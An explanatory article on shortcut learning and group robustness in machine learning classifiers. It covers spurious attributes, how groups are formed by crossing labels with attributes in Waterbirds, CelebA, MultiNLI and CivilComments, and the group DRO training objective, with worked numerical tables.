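# Group robustness and shortcut learning: how groups are defined from class labels and spurious attributes

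## Shortcuts and why average accuracy hides them

Group robustness is the study of how to build classifiers that work on every identifiable part of their data, not only on average. It is needed largely because of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, such as the background of a photograph, and fails when the cue and the answer don't match. Researchers usually respond by dividing the data into groups according to the suspected cue, then training and judging the model by its performance on the group where it does worst.

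A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one answer from a fixed list. The correct answer for a given example is its class label, $y$: "cow", "camel", "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with a great many adjustable numbers (parameters), and training adjusts those numbers on examples that already carry labels. A loss function $\ell$ scores each answer, low for a confident right answer and high for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

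$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Minimising the average loss over the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. Every example counts equally, and the formula does not depend on how the network arrived at its answer.

Developers then test the network on examples they held back from training, called the test set. They usually shuffle all their data and split it at random, so that training and test examples come from the same distribution (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"). This test reveals when a network has merely memorised its training examples. But a network can still score well by using any regularity that holds throughout the data, whether or not anyone wanted the network to use it.

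An attribute, $a$, is any property of an example, other than its label, that somebody could record, such as the ground an animal stands on or the hospital that took an X-ray. The core feature is the property the model is supposed to rely on, such as the animal's shape. Researchers define "spurious" in several competing ways. As a working definition, a spurious attribute is one that is correlated with the class label in the training data but that the model is not supposed to rely on.

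### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on i.i.d. test data but fails on systematically different data. Only some of all possible rules fit the training examples, and some of those overfit and fail on the i.i.d. test set. The rules that pass include both the intended rule and the shortcuts.

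Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a toy dataset of white stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network of three fully connected layers trained on these images easily classified new ones with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the images by position.

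At least three rules classify the original images correctly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three are right on every image the training distribution can produce, so they have the same accuracy on any test set drawn from it, however large. Telling them apart requires different images. For instance, randomising the objects' size would expose a rule that counts pixels. The data alone did not determine which rule the network would learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

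In real data, a spurious attribute rarely matches the class perfectly, but average accuracy can still hide a shortcut. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a dataset stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground scores 95%, yet it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The test set already contains these examples, but they make up only 5% of it, so the classifier can get all of them wrong and still appear accurate.

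### Cows, coloured digits and a metal token

Cows are the standard illustration of a background shortcut. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment with cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, where a network can reduce its training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. Neither example measures how often this happens.

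Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by passing animals) in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from some locations, then tested it at those locations and at new ones. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal images at the training locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first, so background was probably not the whole cause of the gap. These results are for a 2018 network, but unfamiliar locations are still a problem. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for recognising wildlife across regions, still uses the dataset as a test.

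Arjovsky and colleagues built a controlled test of reliance on colour from images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A network that used only colour would therefore score about 85% in training and 10% in the test. A network trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, while the same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.5% and 73.0%.

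A well-known example comes from medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a random positive case is ranked above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Because of this difference in pneumonia rates, ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two, but 0.815 on patients from the third system, in Indiana.

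Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in prevalence was the cause by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on test data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score at those two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease therefore improved the network's result on the usual test but worsened it elsewhere.

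Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left and right, and its appearance varies by hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and its heat maps highlighted the token. But the network did not need the token, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the tokens would therefore have left other traces of the hospital in the image. This network was also separate from the pneumonia classifier, so the popular claim that the classifier "only looked at token types", made in The Gradient's 2020 magazine article *Shortcuts*, goes beyond the evidence.

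### Why training settles on the cue

The simplest reason a network learns a shortcut is that the cue predicts the training labels. In the coloured digits, colour predicted them better than shape did, so ignoring colour would have raised the average loss, which is what ERM minimises. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) attributes shortcut learning to loosely specified tasks, in which the network receives images and labels but no information about what makes a waterbird a waterbird.

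But predictiveness can't fully explain why networks rely on a spurious cue, because they also do so when the core feature is equally predictive. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which one simple feature and several complex ones each fully determined the label. After training, they scrambled one kind of feature at a time. The AUC stayed at 1.00 when they scrambled the complex features but fell to about 0.5 when they scrambled the simple one, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features. This held across architectures.

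*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested cues that were less predictive than the core feature. It separates a feature's predictivity (how often it points to the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The core feature was right 90% of the time and the cue 85%. When the cue was made 64 times larger in amplitude, networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and depth increased it. In images, making the cue's object larger had the same effect, which may be one reason why backgrounds, which cover most of the picture, are such common shortcuts.

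More training data can help, but only on a condition. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule costs a fixed number of bits $L$ to describe, plus an average of $D$ excess bits for each of the $N$ training labels it predicts imperfectly, and training behaves as if it sought the smallest total $L + N \cdot D$. A simple cue has a small $L$, so it wins when data are scarce. The core feature overtakes it at

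$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{cue}}}{D_{\text{cue}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

which is a usable number only if the core feature is the better predictor. In their own version of the coloured digits it was, and networks moved from colour to shape as the dataset grew. In the 2019 version colour predicts better, and more of the same data would never bring the switch. Marty and colleagues also found a danger at the other end. They added small watermarks, which were hard to learn and very predictive within the training data, and with enough examples the networks left shape for the watermarks. Over all their configurations the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The test bed was a single semi-synthetic one, with features far more separable than those in photographs.

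### Correlation, simplicity and reliance

For a linear model the relation between these quantities is exact. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, split each input into a core part $x$ and a cue $s$, with $d$ numbers in each, following a joint Gaussian distribution. The label depends on $x$ plus noise; once $x$ is known, $s$ adds nothing. They fit the model by ERM with squared loss and a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameters. To measure reliance they keep the cue, replace the core part with an unrelated draw $\tilde{x}$, and see how far the output still follows the original label:

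$$C = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}, s),\, y\big)$$

A model that ignores the cue has $C = 0$. Their theorem gives the value near which $C$ lies, with high probability, when $n$ and $d$ are large. Take the easiest case, in which the label depends on one core coordinate of variance 1, and that coordinate has correlation $\rho$ with one cue coordinate of variance $v$ and no correlation with anything else. The formula then reduces to

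$$C = \frac{\rho^2\,\tau}{(1+\tau)(1+\tau/v) - \rho^2}$$

where $\tau$ is an effective penalty that grows with $\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $v = 1$, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 raises $C$ from about 0.03 to 0.20. The variance $v$ stands for simplicity. Bombari and Mondelli call a cue simple when its variation is concentrated in a few strong directions, as in a blue background whose pixels all change together. Holding the correlation at 0.9 and cutting $v$ to 0.1 reduces $C$ to about 0.06. They checked the tendency on photographs of boats and trucks, where spreading the background's variation over more directions made a model rely on it less.

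When $\tau = 0$, $C$ vanishes whatever the correlation, so a linear model with more examples than parameters and no penalty learns, on average, to ignore the cue. This result does not extend to neural networks. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a simple model with far more parameters than examples (fixed random features under a trained linear layer) behaves like the linear model with a positive penalty, even when the developer sets none. A two-layer network that they trained on coloured digits also relied on colour, even with almost no penalty.

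They also prove that when examples are plentiful relative to $d$ and the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, the penalty with the lowest test loss falls in a range where reliance on the cue is positive and still rises with the penalty. Developers normally tune the penalty on an ordinary test set, so they will pick a model that relies on the cue to some extent, because it has lower loss on data from the same source.

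### Dividing the data

The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on patients from both of its training hospitals together. Scored separately, it reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, about what networks trained on either hospital alone had achieved (0.802 and 0.750). Its advantage disappeared because recognizing the hospital does not help when all the patients come from the same one. Scoring by hospital required no new X-rays, only a record of where each one came from.

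Group robustness builds on this approach by naming an attribute the model may rely on, dividing the data by class and that attribute, and requiring good results in every group. In the cow and camel example, this means separate scores for cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Another survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), compares the two training goals. ERM minimises the loss averaged over all the data, while the robust alternative minimises the loss of the group where it is largest. Dividing the data exposes a shortcut only if at least a few examples have a cue that disagrees with the label. The stars-and-moons training set had none, so dividing it by location would not have exposed the shortcut.

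Measuring accuracy by group reveals a shortcut only if the groups are defined by the right attribute. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency-department ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only later, when they looked through the images by hand. Grouping the X-rays by hospital would not have separated the two departments, because both are at Mount Sinai.

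## Groups formed by crossing class labels with an attribute

Zech and colleagues divided their X-rays by hospital alone, whereas most work on group robustness divides the data by the class label as well. Write $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of class labels and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of values the attribute can take. An example with label $y$ and attribute value $a$ then belongs to the group

$$g = (y, a), \qquad m = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|$$

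where $m$ is the number of groups. Two labels and a two-valued attribute make four groups, as with the cows and camels on grass and sand.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined groups this way in three datasets, and researchers have largely continued to do so. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, still cross the label with an attribute and call the resulting groups "subpopulations". Each training example is labelled with its group $g$, but the model never receives $g$ as an input, because the group of a new photograph is normally unknown. Researchers use $g$ to evaluate the model and, in methods such as group DRO (which minimises the loss of the worst group), to train it.

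Groups where the attribute predicts the right label, such as cows on grass, are called majority groups, and groups where it predicts the wrong label, such as cows on sand, are called minority groups. They are named for their usual sizes, though a minority group can be large.

Crossing class labels with an attribute requires the attribute to have distinct values. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting models that rely on a misleading cue. They could record a watermark as present or absent, but background colour and object size had no natural pair of values, so they assigned values arbitrarily.

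Some pairs may also have no examples. In one collection of chest X-rays, the label is pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the attribute is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat it. No healthy patient in the collection appears to have a drain, so only three of the four groups exist. Park and colleagues removed one of the four groups from the training set of coloured digits and still tested on all four. Group DRO scored 44.1% on its worst group, compared with more than 70% when all four groups were present and colour matched the label up to 95% of the time.

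### Four datasets and their groups

Four datasets recur throughout this research, each with a different method for recording the attribute of every example.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which gives the species and outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as grebes and mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or a forest. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Because they chose each background, they knew the attribute of every image.

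Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set (held-out data for choosing training settings) and the test set. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. With the training proportions, it would have had only about 14 waterbirds on land, and one more mistake would have changed that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. They could balance the backgrounds only because they controlled how the images were made, and they warn that a validation set drawn from skewed data would make tuning noisier. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the skew in their validation data and found that having so few minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable.

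*MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in Waterbirds are labeled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and provides a corrected version of the dataset. The error still appears in the species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. The three mislabeled names all contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns probably caused the mistake. An Eastern Towhee pasted onto a forest then counts as a waterbird on land, the smallest group, and a model that correctly predicts "landbird" is scored as wrong, which lowers its accuracy on that group.

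Copies of Waterbirds can also differ slightly because people who regenerate the dataset may use different random seeds, as *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) notes about its own copy. Small differences between published results on the dataset are therefore hard to interpret.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs already annotated with many traits. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the class label and gender as the attribute. Among the 162,770 training images, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. The validation set has only 182 blond men, because the dataset consists of existing photographs and more could not be created.

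In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers produced the data, and negation words are far more common in the contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues recorded this attribute with a word search, counting a pair as having negation if its second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values make six groups. Contradictions make up 76.1% of the pairs with one of these words and 30.0% of the rest. The list is crude, and one contradiction with "didn't" in its second sentence counts as having no negation. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) still used the short list in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

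Sagawa and colleagues also had to make their own split of MultiNLI, because the official test set can be scored only through online leaderboards, where they could not have measured accuracy by group. They pooled the public data and put 50% into training, 20% into validation and 30% into testing, which left more examples than usual for measuring accuracy on the rare groups.

The task in CivilComments is to tell toxic comments on online articles from harmless ones. At least ten crowdworkers judged the toxicity of each comment, and crowdworkers also recorded which identities it mentions. The attribute is based on these mentions, not on who wrote the comment. In the coarse version, which Idrissi and colleagues use, the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white). Crossing it with toxicity gives four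 groups. Among comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

The training sets divide as follows.

| Dataset | Class label | Group sizes by attribute value | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | on land: 3,498 | on water: 184 |
| | waterbird | on land: 56 | on water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | women: 71,629 | men: 66,874 |
| | blond | women: 22,880 | men: 1,387 |
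| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments (coarse) | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |

Some minority groups in this table are very large. Sagawa and colleagues identify contradictions without a negation word as a group where the correlation fails, and these 57,498 examples make up 28% of the training set. In CelebA, women are more likely than average to be blond, so gender is misleading for women who are not blond, yet they are the largest group in the dataset. Researchers worry most about small groups for which the attribute is misleading, such as the 1,387 blond men.

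### The fine version of CivilComments

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of datasets whose test data differ from the training data, treats the eight identities separately. It forms 16 groups, one of toxic and one of harmless comments for each identity. These groups overlap. One training comment, which asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, belongs to two groups, while a comment that mentions no identity belongs to none. Crossing all eight yes/no attributes with the two labels would instead give $2^8 \times 2 = 512$ groups that do not overlap. Koh and colleagues trained one model that way, and it did about as well as their others.

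Rarer identities were merged so that every group would be large enough to evaluate. For example, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist were combined into "other religions". The smallest group in the test set is toxic comments that mention other religions, with 520 examples, and the largest is non-toxic comments that mention women, with 14,179.

Koh and colleagues say they did not group by identity alone because two identities could have equal accuracy even though the model wrongly flags harmless comments about one and overlooks toxic comments about the other. They report the accuracy in each of the 16 groups for models trained to balance toxic and harmless comments. Weighting these figures by the group sizes in the test set gives an accuracy of about 90.4% on comments that mention Christians, the highest of the eight identities. But the same models identified only 69.2% of the toxic comments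 that mention Christians, the lowest figure in any of the 16 groups. For comments that mention Black people, the models did worse on the harmless ones (72.2%) than on the toxic ones (79.6%).

The group sizes may explain this. In the test set, about 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 9% of those that mention Christians and 11% of all training comments. A model that learned these associations would lean towards "toxic" for comments that mention Black people and "harmless" for those that mention Christians. The coarse version gives both kinds of comment the same attribute value, so it can't separate these two errors.

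### A rule that looks only at the background

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land, and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background would be right on the landbirds on land and the waterbirds on water, and wrong on the other 240 images.

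| How the data are divided | Group | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | all images | 4,555 of 4,795 | 95.0% |
| By label | landbirds | 3,498 of 3,682 | 95.0% |
| | waterbirds | 1,057 of 1,113 | 95.0% |
| By background | land | 3,498 of 3,554 | 98.4% |
| | water | 1,057 of 1,241 | 85.2% |
| By label and background | landbirds on land | 3,498 of 3,498 | 100% |
| | landbirds on water | 0 of 184 | 0% |
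| | waterbirds on land | 0 of 56 | 0% |
| | waterbirds on water | 1,057 of 1,057 | 100% |

A classifier that used only the background would get 95% accuracy on each kind of bird, because Sagawa and colleagues put 5% of each kind on the wrong background. A classifier that recognised birds by shape and made random mistakes on 5% of them would get the same two scores, so accuracy by label can't distinguish the two.

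Dividing by background gives accuracies of 98.4% on land and 85.2% on water, but this gap exists only because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Misplaced landbirds therefore make up a larger share of the water scenes than misplaced waterbirds do of the land scenes. With equal numbers of both birds and the same 95% matching, the rule would score 95% on each background. A developer who saw the gap would probably conclude instead that the classifier has some trouble with water scenes, perhaps because there are fewer of them. Only the crossed groups expose the shortcut, because only they separate the images where bird and background don't match from the rest.

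Idrissi and colleagues describe the Waterbirds attribute as whether the bird appears in its natural habitat. Splitting the images into two groups this way already uses the label, since a forest is the right habitat only for a landbird. The split would expose a classifier that relied only on the background, which would score 100% on birds in their own habitat and 0% on the others. But it would miss other failures that the four crossed groups would reveal. A classifier that answered "landbird" for every image would score 76.8% on birds in their own habitat and 76.7% on the others, but 0% on both of the crossed groups that contain waterbirds.

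The background is an unusually strong cue. In CelebA, the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for both women and men, so knowing the gender doesn't improve on the 85.1% accuracy of always guessing "not blond". In the coarse version of CivilComments, the best guess is "not toxic" whatever the attribute, which is right 88.7% of the time. In MultiNLI, guessing "contradiction" for pairs with a negation word and "entailment" for the rest is right 38.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always guessing "entailment".

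A network can't do well on these three datasets by using the attribute alone, but using it alongside other evidence can still lower its accuracy on some groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on CelebA with ERM, and it scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. Waterbirds is therefore the clearest of the four datasets for teaching, but it may exaggerate how completely a real model replaces the intended feature with a cue.

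Researchers can now test vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, on the same four Waterbirds groups without training them on the dataset. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a prompt that asks such a model whether the picture shows a landbird or a waterbird and tells it to ignore the background. In such a test, the groups are used only to score the answers.

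### Grouping by region alone

Some datasets have groups defined by the attribute alone. FMoW, another dataset in *WILDS*, consists of satellite images to be classified into 62 kinds of building or land use. Koh and colleagues group the images only by region (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), so $g = a$, and report the accuracy of the worst region.

The aim here, unlike in Waterbirds, is a model that works in every region, including those with far fewer images. The model may legitimately use regional differences, since a school can look different in Africa and in Europe, so there is no reason to make it ignore the region. Crossing class with region would also be impractical, because it would give $62 \times 5 = 310$ groups, and the 1,582 African training images would be spread over 62 classes, an average of about 26 per class.

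Koh and colleagues trained a network on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. It scored 53.0% on average and 32.3% in Africa. Lack of data doesn't fully explain the gap. Oceania has about as few training images as Africa (1,641), yet the network scored 59.1% there. On test images from the same years as the training data, the network scored 69.1% in Africa, well above its average of 59.7%. When they replaced half of the training images with later ones, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%.

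When groups are defined by region alone, each region's score depends on its mix of classes. Koh and colleagues found that single residential units are much more common in the African images than elsewhere, and recreational facilities much rarer, and they suspect that this explains part of the drop. A network that was equally accurate on each class in every region could still score lower in Africa if the classes it most often gets wrong were more common there. Scoring each class separately within each region would show whether the class mix contributes to the drop, but most of those groups would be too small to measure well.

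### Free-form answers

The recipe assumes that each example has a class label, fixed before the model answers. When a language model answers in free text, there is often no such label. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) studied shortcuts in this setting by further training Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving arithmetic word problems, and following instructions such as a limit on sentence length.

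Their training data paired good ("chosen") answers with bad ("rejected") ones, and they planted cues in the chosen answers. For instance, an irrelevant date might appear in most of the chosen answers about a passage but in none of the rejected ones. Other training sets were too narrow. In one, the chosen answer was always "no answer", and in another, every correct solution to a word problem was a number from 1 to 5. Each cue or restriction affected either 10% or 90% of the data.

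The researchers compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce the chosen answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers that are each marked as good or bad. The researchers trained 162 models, one for each combination of three models, nine kinds of planted pattern, three methods and two levels, and tested them on a broader range of questions than the training data covered.

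The results, averaged over the three model sizes, were mixed. When the share of "no answer" examples rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy after SFT fell from 46.5% to 10.8%, while accuracy after DPO fell from 30.9% to 28.4%. Accuracy after SFT rose from 53.8% to 64.3% when the arithmetic answers were restricted to the range 1 to 5, although this was expected to lower it. With the irrelevant dates, accuracy after SFT rose from 39.9% to 42.3%.

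It is hard to tell from the date result whether the models learned the shortcut, because Shuieh and colleagues report only one overall accuracy for each trained model. That figure can't distinguish a model that ignored the dates from one that started adding dates everywhere, which would spoil some answers and not others.

Crossed groups are hard to build here because each question has its own correct answer, so there is no short list of labels to cross with an attribute. "Correct" and "incorrect" can't replace the label, because they describe the model's own answer, which is what is being measured. The attribute also can't be recorded in advance, because a superfluous date, unlike a background, isn't part of the input and appears at test time only if the model writes one. A researcher could instead divide the test questions by whether a good answer needs a date, and then count how often the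 model adds one where it doesn't belong. That would show reliance on the cue, but each cue would need its own division of the questions.

Crossing class labels with an attribute fits better when a model judges answers instead of writing them. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model. The reward model learns from chosen and rejected answers, so "chosen" or "rejected" can serve as the class label. Crossing this label with the presence of a date would give four groups, though in the data of Shuieh and colleagues the group of rejected answers with a date would be empty. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used *UNMASK*, a system that automatically searches text data for misleading cues, to find interpretable spurious correlations in RewardBench2, a set of preference data for reward models. They applied only the steps that find and check cues to these data.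 Their results for retraining a model on groups built from such cues come from text classifiers, where the class labels already existed.

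## Training for the worst group

Group labels can also change what a model learns. ERM already gives each group a weight, although nobody chose it. The average loss over the training set is

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land have a share of 73.0% and waterbirds on land have 1.2%, so a network that gets every waterbird on land wrong loses only 1.2 points of average accuracy. These shares often reflect how somebody happened to collect the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they had. The shares then depend on what doctors tended to order at the time, and they may change as clinical practice does.

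### The worst mixture is a single group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the training distribution with a whole set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and minimises the loss on the worst of them. The choice of set matters. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can include implausible ones and make the model too pessimistic. They used a narrower version called group DRO, which other researchers had proposed for different kinds of shift. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

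$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, and the numbers $q_g$ are the shares of the groups in some possible test set. One mixture has equal shares of all four Waterbirds groups, and another consists entirely of waterbirds on land. The model should do as well as possible on the worst mixture:

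$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The inner maximum is easy to find. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry:

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss of the worst group:

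$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose a network has losses of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 1.2 on landbirds on water, 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. Its average loss on the training set is 0.19. If the four groups were equally common, the average would be 0.875. No mixture of the groups gives an average above 2.0, the loss on the worst group, which group DRO tries to reduce.

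The argument holds only if the loss is an average over examples. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out that the argument fails for measures that are ratios of two averages, because the value on a mixture is not the weighted average of the group values. It fails for AUC for a similar reason. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had a higher AUC on its two hospitals together than on either one alone, and a weighted average can't be higher than both of the values it combines.

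### How the weights change during training

The group with the highest loss changes as the network learns. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group afresh at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and adjusts all the weights gradually. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples, sampling the groups equally often, and compute each group's loss.
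2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights move.
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$.

The table below shows one update with the losses above, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, which is large enough to make the change visible.

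| Group | Share in ERM | Loss | Weight before | After multiplying | After dividing by 1.674 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 0.730 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| landbirds on water | 0.038 | 1.2 | 0.250 | 0.456 | 0.272 |
| waterbirds on land | 0.012 | 2.0 | 0.250 | 0.680 | 0.406 |
| waterbirds on water | 0.220 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.276 | 0.165 |

Waterbirds on land now have 41% of the weight, compared with 1% under ERM. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would put 98% of the weight on this group. In real training, the group's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weight then moves towards whichever group has the highest loss.

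The extra work adds less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

### When the network already fits every group

Sagawa and colleagues first trained networks under standard settings, with mostly disappointing results. Both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the examples in every training group correctly. When the loss is almost zero on every group, the average and the maximum are too, so the two objectives no longer favour different networks. Both methods failed only on new examples from the rare groups.

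They then stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way was to raise $\lambda$ in the penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Another was to stop training early, after a single pass through the training data for the image networks. Finally, they searched over combinations of settings and kept the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, with ERM first and group DRO second.

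| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |
| Best of the search | 63.7% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 88.9% | 66.4% / 77.7% |

The paper's most striking result is the rise in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 21.3% with ERM to 84.6% with group DRO, but both figures come from networks trained with the strong penalty. That penalty made ERM much worse than it had been under standard settings. The network could no longer fit all the training data, so its errors fell on the smallest groups, where they add least to the average loss, and it got only 35.7% of its worst training group right. A developer would not choose that network, so it is fairer to compare the best networks from the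 search. In that comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

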